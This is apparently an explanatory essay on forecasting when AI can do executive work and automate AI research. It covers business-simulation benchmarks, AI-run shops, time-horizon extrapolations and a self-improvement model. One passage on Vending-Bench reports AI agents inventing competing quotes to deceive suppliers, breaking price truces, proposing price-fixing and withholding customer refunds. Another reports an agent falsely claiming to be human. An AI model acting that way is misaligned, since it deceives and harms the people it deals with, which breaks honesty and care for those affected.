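Executive work has no equivalent of a time horizon or a count of merged code. Its results arrive slowly and depend a good deal on luck. Suppose one kind of manager succeeds with 60% of new businesses and another kind with 50%. An experimenter would need nearly 400 businesses run by each kind, and a year or more of waiting, to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards.

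Even a year's accounts aren't enough to judge how well a manager did. A shop that loses money this year may be failing, or it may be winning customers who will stay for ten years. Owners and staff may also disagree about whether profit or steady jobs should count as success. Results depend heavily on competitors and suppliers, whom the manager doesn't control. Someone also has to answer in court when a decision goes badly wrong, and a benchmark can't test that legal responsibility.

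Some experimenters test an AI on a simulated business, which they can rerun, but the simulation leaves out anything they didn't think to include. Others have an AI run a real business, which gives them only one trial.

### Simulated businesses

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, built the best-known simulation, Vending-Bench 2. An agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. It also has to handle failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

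Each run starts with $500. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average, as Futurism reported. By August 2026 the best average was $11,182, from Claude Opus 5, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about 18% of the human estimate. (The comparison assumes that Opus 5 ran its machine alone. Vending Times links the figure to a contest between three models, but according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won that contest.)

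Newer models don't always earn more. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor but behaved better, with none of the deception that Andon Labs had seen in earlier Claude models. Deception returned with Claude Fable 5, which told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that didn't exist, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 5 also invented quotes, and it broke 11 price truces with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two. Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while TechRepublic notes that GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The simulation has no regulator, so a model loses little by ignoring limits that a human executive has to respect. In a real company,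 conduct like this could cost far more in fines and lost customers than it brings in.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests something closer to a chief executive's job. The agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds product research and negotiates with large clients. It pays costs immediately, but the revenue they produce may take weeks to arrive. The agent has to infer how satisfied customers are and how much they would pay from cancellations, support tickets and a simulated social network. Meanwhile, competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect.

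Sixteen models had three attempts each. These are the best runs of the top four, next to a simple set of rules that makes no use of AI while it runs the company:

| Manager | Final cash, best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | $15.8 million | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 runs |
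| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 runs |

The few simple rules that beat the AI models had an advantage, because Chen and colleagues found them by trying out different settings in the simulator and keeping the best. The AI models had no such practice. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported earlier results in which Fable 5 made $47.15 million and two other models also beat the rules. GPT-5.5 was one of them, with $21.3 million, but in the current version its best run ends with $33,260. Three runs per model are too few to rank models with much confidence when results vary this much.

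The way the models ran the company is more informative than what they earned. Opus 4.8 attracted many customers early and had none left by the middle of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol wound its customer base down to zero by day 420, which costs little when the world ends on day 500 but would alarm the owner of a real company. Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base until the end and went on revising its plans. When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested finished below its starting cash, so the long horizon isn't the only difficulty. (A new company that has to spend before it earns might lose money in 50 days under any manager, though.)

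*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is a similar simulation that adds employees, a growing payroll and hostile clients. Only three of 12 models consistently finished the simulated year with more than the $200,000 they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging $1.27 million. One typical failure was taking on too much at once.

### Real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs began with Project Vend, an experiment in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could research products on the web and request restocking by email. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into steep discounts.

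For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius better tools and an AI manager, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which set targets. The Decoder reported that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, although the AI CEO struggled with authority. Weeks with a loss became rare. But it is hard to tell how much the AI manager contributed because, according to MarketNews' *Project Vend*, Anthropic kept changing the setup, including by adding customer-management software. A similar machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

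In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and the goal of making a profit. Luna found contractors, advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and hired two sales staff. It also ordered 1,000 disposable seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale, and it made mistakes in the staff rota that closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026).

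Luna predicted that the shop would turn a profit in three months, but the founders said this was unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Citing Bloomberg, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reported that the shop soon lost about $13,000 and that Luna calculated it needed around $500 a day in sales to break even. According to Slashdot, a reporter who visited in September found no customers and mounting losses.

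The shop's losses are weak evidence about Luna, because a human manager on the same street might have lost money too, and nobody ran a second shop for comparison. The ordering and rota mistakes are better evidence, because a competent human manager would rarely make them. In Stockholm, Andon Labs gave another agent a café to run, and business boomed in the first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Many of those customers presumably came out of curiosity about an AI-run café.

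### Professional work and delegation

Benchmarks of paid professional work cover less of an executive's job but have many more tasks. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks that involve producing documents, slides, diagrams or spreadsheets. AI has already reached parity with industry experts on it. GPT-4o won or tied only 13.7% of its comparisons with human work, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reported. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led the version run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with a rating of 1890. That rating ranks models and is not a percentage of human ability.

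The Remote Labor Index is harder. Its 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation, represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, or an average of about 25 hours each. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Fable 5 set that record on only 218 of the projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the judges had finished. It would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the others, as The Decoder reported.

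Scores are higher on Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 long professional tasks whose results can be checked. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of them, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, and the next two models are three tasks behind.

Brand and Burnham argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that even very high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. In executive work, defining the task is often the hard part.

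Executives also rely on other people to get work done. *TheAgentCompany* simulates a small software company in which agents have to talk to coworkers as well as write code and browse the web. The best agent in the original tests completed 30% of the tasks. AnotherWrapper's *The Agent Company* lists scores of up to 52.4%. These are a poor guide to what AI can do now, because the top entry is a 2025 model and the scores apparently include partial credit.

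Delegation is easier to measure on its own when the subordinates are also AI. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let models pass work to others in a pool of 11. Perfect delegation would have scored 15 to 31 percentage points higher than the models did. Delegating to people is presumably harder, since they can lose interest or hide bad news.

| Test | Executive tasks it includes | What it leaves out |
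|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Planning, pricing, bargaining | Staff, regulators, any goal except cash |
| CEO-Bench | Budgeting, strategy, negotiating with clients | Managing people, compliance, security, fundraising |
| YC-Bench | Choosing contracts, managing staff and payroll | Real employees and clients |
| Project Vend and Andon Market | Ordering, pricing, dealing with outsiders; at Andon Market also hiring and rotas | Large budgets, layers of human management, legal responsibility |
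| TheAgentCompany | Working with colleagues | Authority over them |
| GDPval, Remote Labor Index, Agents' Last Exam | Producing professional work to order | Deciding which work to order |
| DecisionBench | Delegating to other AI models | Delegating to people |

None of these tests properly measures whether AI can notice that a goal is wrong. The manager of a failing shop sometimes has to tell the owners to close it, but an experiment that tests whether AI can keep a shop going has no good way to reward that advice.

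### Advice, sign-off and authority

A forecast of automated executive work needs to specify how much authority the AI has. There are three thresholds:

- AI advises. A person weighs the advice and makes the decision. Current systems can already do this, so what remains to forecast is how good the advice will be.
- AI decides with human sign-off. The AI chooses the budget or the supplier, and a person can veto the choice before it takes effect.
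- AI decides alone. People find out afterwards, if at all.

Human sign-off can gradually become a formality without anyone announcing the change. A manager who approves 200 AI decisions a day, at a few seconds each, isn't really deciding anything. A practical check is how often she overrules the AI, and whether results would get worse if she stopped reviewing its decisions.

One business can also be at different thresholds for different decisions. Luna, the AI that sets prices at Andon Market, decided in August 2026 to fire a human employee, as Barmann reported in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026). But Luna can't bear the legal consequences of a personnel decision. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay, according to Fortune (2026). If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs sort out the wages, as bzh.life noted.

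Company law in Delaware and the UK bars AI systems from serving as directors. Delaware, where most of the largest US companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person (a human being) under section 141(b) of its General Corporation Law. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, and an AI system can't take any other seat because it isn't a legal person. UK directors must also exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, so a director who did whatever an AI recommended could breach those duties.

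Under these rules, directors could let an AI set prices or draft the whole budget, and perhaps do most of a chief executive's daily work, but they would remain responsible for supervising it. The law is therefore a bigger obstacle to a milestone that requires AI to hold the office than to one that only requires AI to make the decisions.

### Whether executive ability will lag

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the best-known person to expect AI executives fairly soon, though his confidence is weak evidence because he sells AI. In 2025 he said "shame on me" if OpenAI isn't the first big company with an AI chief executive (eWeek, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, 2025). He spoke of single-digit years and expected AI to be able to run a whole OpenAI department soon, Storyboard18 reported. In February 2026 he told Forbes that he ultimately wants to hand the company over to an AI (Agarwal, 2026).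 His remark in New Delhi that month was more cautious than the headlines. He said superintelligence would do his job better "at some point on its development curve" (Angelo, 2026), which gives no date and assumes an AI far beyond today's.

The better argument for a short gap is that general ability carries over from one kind of work to another. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers, covering AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI mostly improves broadly and continuously, with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow areas. Fable 5 topped both CEO-Bench and the Remote Labor Index, which have little in common. Research and executive work also both involve budget decisions.

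Those who expect AI's executive skills to lag argue that they are harder to train. AI companies can improve a model at coding by letting it attempt a problem thousands of times and rewarding the attempts that pass the tests. A real merger happens only once, so a model can't practice it this way. Simulations can supply more practice, but a model may learn to exploit the simulator. Chen and colleagues avoided using AI to play most of the other parties because, in Vending-Bench, an AI-simulated supplier can reward an agent for promises it couldn't keep in reality. Today's coding agents also get little practice at management because, according to *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026), they all do tasks themselves without directing others.

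People may also keep executive authority even when AI can do the work. An AI executive would need approval from the executives it would replace. Altman also discussed people's preference for a human face as an obstacle in the same 2025 conversation that eWeek reported.

The scarcity of training signals is a good reason to expect some lag in ability, and the simulations offer a little support for this. In its best run on CEO-Bench, GPT-5.5 finished with less money than Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. That would be surprising if general ability carried over smoothly, though it could be luck. But human executives also learn from few big decisions, and the lag could be short if AI learns to generalize from few examples, as Cotra expects of systems produced by automated AI research. The argument about authority doesn't depend on how AI learns, but competition could weaken it, because a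 board that keeps losing business to faster rivals has a reason to give up its veto.

### What executive work adds to a forecast

A forecaster who starts from coding and AI research has to judge how much later AI will make executive decisions as well as the best human executives. A reasonable estimate is zero to six years after AI research is automated, with a central guess of about two. The gap could be zero if running a research laboratory turns out to require the same skills. Six years would allow three two-year rounds of learning from real businesses.

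Adding this allowance, which has a half-width of three years, widens a narrow forecast more than a wide one. If two uncertainties are independent and roughly symmetric, with half-widths *a* and *b*, their sum has a half-width of about √(*a*² + *b*²). A forecaster who is sure of the date of automated research to within two years should therefore be sure of the date for executive work only to within √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 years. If the forecaster's half-width is already 15 years, it rises only to 15.3. Executive work therefore matters most to the forecasts of people who confidently expect automation soon.

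The two uncertainties are probably correlated. If automated research comes late because AI still needs enormous numbers of examples to learn, executive ability will be late for the same reason, which makes the late end of the interval even later. No fixed number of years works for AI that decides alone, because owners and legislators could withhold that authority indefinitely. A better forecast gives a date for the ability and a separate probability that people will hand over the authority.

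## Extrapolating a trend to a date

The simplest way to get a date is to extrapolate from past progress. A forecaster picks an indicator that has been growing, fits its growth rate, decides what level would count as the milestone, and calculates when the trend would reach that level. Then she changes each choice in turn to see how much the date changes.

For an indicator that doubles at a steady rate, the whole calculation is

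months left = doubling time × log₂(milestone level ÷ present level)

An indicator that has to grow 16-fold and doubles every five months has four doublings left, so the wait is 20 months. A 20% error in the doubling time changes the wait by 20%. If the forecaster sets the milestone twice as high as she should, she adds only one doubling, or five months. This is why people extrapolate even when they have only a vague idea of the level the indicator must reach.

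### Time horizon

METR's chart of 80% time horizons goes back to early 2020, when AI could manage tasks of a few seconds. The horizon's growth rate since then depends on the period measured. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's update of 20 November 2026 puts it at about 3.6 months (110 days), according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

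Daniel Kokotajlo once thought that an Automated Coder (AC) would need an 80% horizon of three years. He cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours when Anthropic released it in April 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or nine doublings from 4 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach one year in April 2029. At the historical rate of 210 days per doubling, it would reach one year in mid-2031.

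In the same update, Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In this simple calculation, that change moves the date 13 months earlier, while cutting the requirement from three years to one moves it about six months earlier. His actual median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The main weakness of the method is that nobody knows which time horizon an AC needs. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to an AC.

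### The gap between 50% and 80%

The growth rate also depends on the success rate used to measure the horizon. The LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 about 14 hours at 50% and about 1 hour at 80%. The two models are about six months apart, so the 50% horizon doubled every 2.3 months and the 80% horizon every 4.8 months. But extending the comparison by two months, to Mythos Preview, shortens the 80% doubling time to 2.5 months, and a trend that changes this much with one added model is a poor basis for a date.

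OpenAI's data from real research tasks show a similar gap. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time tasks double in length, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, a pace at which doubling would take 18 months. These horizons are weakly supported, because the curve rests on only two bands of task length and the 80% values lie far below both. Naam's complaint about slow growth inside OpenAI concerns the 80% horizon, and growth in the 50% horizon looks much closer to METR's trend.

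### The measurement ceiling

METR can't measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks. The longest task in the suite it used until November took 30 hours. Todd estimated from Anthropic's capability index that Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, which was too long for METR to measure. He also expected an 80% horizon of about 6 hours, which METR could measure, and the result was about 4 hours.

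Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's newer evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week. The new suite can therefore measure longer horizons, but a horizon based on estimates of how long people would take is less certain than one based on times METR measured.

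The rule of thumb Naam cites, a doubling of the 80% horizon for about every five ECI points, avoids the ceiling. At Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At that rate, the horizon would double every 3.7 months. At roughly 28 points a year, the pace implied by METR's report on Anthropic, it would double about every two months. These conversions all assume that the old relationship still holds, so they are not new evidence about task length.

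### Software tasks that are easy to check

The horizon depends on which tasks are measured. In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considered software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He estimated that in March 2026 the 50% horizon on these tasks was between a month and several years, if the AI's budget was about what it would cost to have a person do the work. He put this at around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, where he had expected a factor of about four, and he thought a factor well above 100 was plausible.

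AI does so well on these tasks because it can write its own tests and then keep revising the program until it passes. A bad decision usually does little harm because the tests expose it. Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code quality was low. On a hard AI research task that was also easy to check, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, and it had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue.

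A horizon 20 times as long is 4.3 doublings further along the trend, which makes the forecast date 17 months earlier if each doubling takes four months. The horizon is shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies, which makes the date four to six months later. The choice of tasks can therefore shift the forecast by almost two years if the required horizon stays the same.

Greenblatt discounted the long horizon because little AI research consists of such tasks. Experiments are often expensive to run, and somebody has to judge what the results mean. He also expected that at the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on these tasks would be years to decades, but the 90% horizon would be only hours or days. Still, partly because of the long horizon, he raised his probability that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

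### Exponential and faster-than-exponential curves

Every doubling takes the same time on an exponential curve, while each doubling takes less time than the one before on a faster-than-exponential (or superexponential) curve. All the projections in the table start from Mythos Preview's 4 hours in April 2026 and assume that the next doubling takes four months, so they differ only in the curve they follow after that.

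| Each further doubling takes | 80% horizon of one working year | 80% horizon of three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | October 2030 | January 2032 |
| The same time | April 2029 | October 2029 |
| 10% less time | April 2028 | July 2028 |
| 20% less time | September 2027 | October 2027 |

The choice of curve changes the date at which the horizon reaches one year by three years. Tripling the required horizon adds 15 months in the top row but only about one month in the bottom row, where the horizon would become infinite after 20 months. The exact horizon an AC requires therefore matters little to someone who expects a steep curve.

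Greenblatt thinks an infinite horizon makes sense because an AI that reliably notices and repairs its own mistakes could keep going on a task of any length. Beyond some point, each doubling of the horizon should therefore be easier than the last. Todd similarly argues that an AI with the planning skills for a task of several weeks should be able to handle one of several months.

A reader of Todd's newsletter objected that a junior programmer who can build a large feature in a few weeks, with little supervision, can't necessarily guide a million-line project for several years. The objection is persuasive where longer projects need different skills, such as deciding what the software should become. It is weaker for the tasks Greenblatt studied, where the tests show what remains to be done.

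There are too few measurements to tell whether the doubling time is shrinking steadily or dropped only once. It fell from 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025 and about 110 in METR's latest update, which is roughly what one would expect if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. A one-off acceleration when reasoning models arrived, followed by steady growth, would look much the same.

A single model's result can also mislead. AI 2027's superexponential curve put the 80% time horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 came out that August with a horizon of 25 minutes, and one commenter on tdo's post called this strong evidence against the curve. The curve was wrong about 2025, but Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours only a few months after the predicted date. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that small changes in acceleration can produce dramatic differences in the date.

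### Coding uplift

The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the project extrapolates uplift minus one. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when an AC arrives. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the AC would arrive in about May 2028.

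The other rows change one input at a time, to values that the project discusses.

| Inputs | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's guesses | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 3.5-month doubling | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at AC | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

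Present uplift matters most because estimates of it differ so much. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 for Mythos Preview, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, a range METR itself considers biased downward. Going from the lowest to the highest of these estimates moves the date by more than two and a half years. The uplift needed for an AC matters least, even though it sounds like the most speculative input.

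The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore doubled about every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in capability. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Eli Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift grows more slowly.

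He argues that exaggeration by the staff wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless it had been getting worse. That holds if they always report twice their real gain. But if they overstate their speed by a factor of 1.4, as the programmers in METR's early-2025 trial did, then the reported 1.25 was really about 0.9, which is a slowdown, and there is no gain to double. The two figures also came from different groups, since the 1.25 was a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey.

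A reader of the August update raised the more basic objection that speeding up human programmers isn't evidence that AI could work without them. An uplift of 20 could mean that AI does 95% of the coding in almost no time and people do the remaining 5%. The company might still prefer its AI to its engineers if AI can do that 5% slowly or badly, but if AI can't do it at all, work would stop without the engineers.

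The project's full model avoids this outcome by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That is a reasonable long-run assumption, but the uplift trend doesn't show when AI will be able to do the last few tasks. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code to run and serve models, so progress on the hardest tasks may lag well behind the average.

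### Revenue

Todd likes revenue as a benchmark because it is the hardest to game. His figures for the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, show revenue growth of 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualized 8 times in early 2026.

The apparent acceleration can be explained by Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing by about ten times a year and OpenAI by three or four. Once Anthropic makes up most of the total, overall growth could settle near Anthropic's pace, or fall if Anthropic runs out of customers to win from its rivals. The AI Futures Project expected a slowdown and used a median current growth rate of 5 to 7 times a year.

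Choosing the milestone is harder. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project extrapolated from revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, and found that it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. With a milestone of $1 trillion, the same growth rate gives a date in late 2028. The project admits that it is unclear what revenue would count as AGI.

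In August the project instead linked revenue to capability, because revenue had grown tenfold with every 15 ECI points. This lets a forecaster account for factors such as slower data centre construction. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power companies reserve for customers. Neither shows whether AI can replace a programmer, and a company could become enormously rich by selling AI that only assists programmers.

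### Share of work at each automation level

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index seems to measure the milestone more directly. The share of work that AI leads rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's graph of all the levels to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in late 2027.

The choice of curve matters even more here because a share can't exceed 100%. Starting from 1%, a straight line through the two values reaches 100% in February 2028. An exponential reaches it in November 2026, which is implausible. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly and flattens near the top, reaches 95% around March 2027.

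That 26% is only at AL4, but a SAR would have to work without supervision, at AL5. Anyone extrapolating to a SAR therefore has to guess when the AL5 line, still at zero in August, will begin to rise.

### Research taste

The definition of a SAR sets the milestone for research taste, which is to match the best human researchers. Forecasters have to estimate how AI's taste currently ranks among human researchers' and how fast it is improving. The AI Futures Project expresses this rate as a slope relating AI's taste to its general progress. In August, Lifland raised his median estimate of the slope from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI's research taste. Brendan Halstead used 2.69 and Kokotajlo used 3.

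In November, Lifland and colleagues assumed that progress would continue in a straight line at its recent rate, which is above the historical rate. They projected a SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty in the inputs.

The main weakness is that researchers can test taste most easily on tasks with easily checked answers, and AI's taste may be best on those tasks. The tasks on which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts were of this kind. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions, though one doubted that this would last, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

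In his post on easily checked tasks, Greenblatt wrote that AI's taste was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to do tasks. He suspected that outside the areas where companies train AI most heavily, taste improves mainly through pretraining (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text), where progress may be two or three times slower than overall progress. At the rate of improvement when he wrote, he thought AI was at least several years from matching the taste of the top human experts. His view predates Opus 5 and the November evidence of acceleration, but METR's new results suggest that the problem remains.

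### The November extrapolations to a SAR

Lifland and colleagues compared several simple methods after METR's Anthropic report came out. Only some of the methods allow for AI further speeding up its own development.

| Method | SAR arrives | Further speed-up from automation |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, straight line | July or September 2027 | Ignored |
| AI's research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Assumes that each point adds more uplift than the last |
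| Shares of work at Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Ignored |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 | Included |
| Self-reported labour uplift, exponential | Mid-2028 | Ignored |

Ignoring the speed-up makes a date too late if everything else is right. Relying on self-reported uplift makes it too early if people exaggerate their uplift, as they probably do, so the mid-2028 date could be too early or too late. Davidson's date holds only if better software can keep accelerating progress without more chips.

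The second method gives December 2027 if the staff's reports are accurate, and July 2027 if AI did no meaningful research a year ago. Oddly, less automation in the past gives an earlier SAR, because all the growth must then have happened within twelve months, which makes the line steeper.

### Whether agreement between methods is reassuring

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, coding uplift and revenue gave basically the same date for an AC, which made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs before the project calculated the dates, which is better than adjusting them afterwards.

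Even so, this is much weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. The same few people guessed the inputs for all three methods, and they knew roughly what date they expected. They admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift inputs. All three methods also rely on the same estimates of how effective compute will grow. If that growth stalls, all three dates will be too early.

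New evidence soon cast doubt on the result the three methods agreed on. Less than three months later, METR's findings implied that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Zvi reported that Lifland's median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. If METR is right, the three methods shared a mistake that comparing them couldn't reveal.

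The November methods also rely on overlapping evidence. The self-reported uplift and the automation levels both come from Anthropic, and METR's report on the company heavily influenced the whole exercise. If these sources overstate Anthropic's progress, most of the dates would shift in the same direction.

The indicators don't agree especially well. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the AI Futures Project's own scoring, uplift had reached only 17% of what AI 2027 predicted for that date, while revenue had reached 80%. Revenue later exceeded the prediction.

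The rules of thumb also conflict when extended far enough. Naam's rule implies that the nine doublings from a 4-hour horizon to a working year take 45 ECI points, and the project's rule implies that 45 points multiply revenue by 1,000. Anthropic alone was earning around $10 billion a year in early 2026, so it would have to earn about $10 trillion a year by the time the horizon reached a working year. Either one of the relationships breaks down, or an AC arrives long before then.

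A better check would use data from another company and a measure that the AI Futures Project didn't choose. OpenAI's real research tasks come closest. The 50% horizon on those tasks was 2.2 hours in October 2026 and was doubling every five months, which would bring it to a working year in late 2030. The 80% horizon was 16 minutes and was doubling every 18 months, so it would take until about 2046. The 2046 date is very sensitive to the October figure. If that figure were 20 minutes instead of 16, the doubling time would fall to about ten months and the date would move to around 2037.

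## Modelling AI that speeds up its own development

Most of the extrapolations above take the pace of progress as given. But once AI does part of the research, the pace depends on how good the AI is. Better AI does more research, the research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training yields better AI from the same chips. This loop could bring a forecast date forward by years or be too weak to matter much.

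Two things limit how much AI can speed up its own development. First, researchers find the easy improvements early, so later ones take more work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. Second, testing new ideas in AI takes computing power, which doesn't increase when more researchers are added.

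### A minimal model

Let A stand for software efficiency. If A doubles, a company can train an equally capable AI with half the computing power. A simple model of how fast A grows is

growth rate of A = k × (research input)^λ × A^(−β)

research input = labour^α × (experiment compute)^(1−α)

The constant k only sets the units. The exponent λ determines how much extra research input helps, and is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The parameter α is labour's share of research input, and experiment compute makes up the rest.

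Now suppose that AI does all the labour, that the number of chips stays fixed, and that doubling A doubles the amount of AI labour, because the same chips can run twice as many copies. Labour then grows in step with A, and the growth rate of A changes as

A^(λα − β)

Progress therefore accelerates only if λα exceeds β. If it does, progress keeps accelerating even without additional chips or people, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion or a software-only singularity.

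The effect of crossing the threshold can be small. Each doubling of A speeds up growth by about 7% if the exponent (λα − β) is +0.1, since 2^0.1 is about 1.07, and slows it by about 7% if the exponent is −0.1. The table shows how long the model takes to reach ten times its starting pace.

| λα − β | If A triples a year at the start | If A starts out growing 2.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
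| 0.2 | 4.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.1 | 8.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 0 | Never; the pace stays the same | Never; the pace stays the same |
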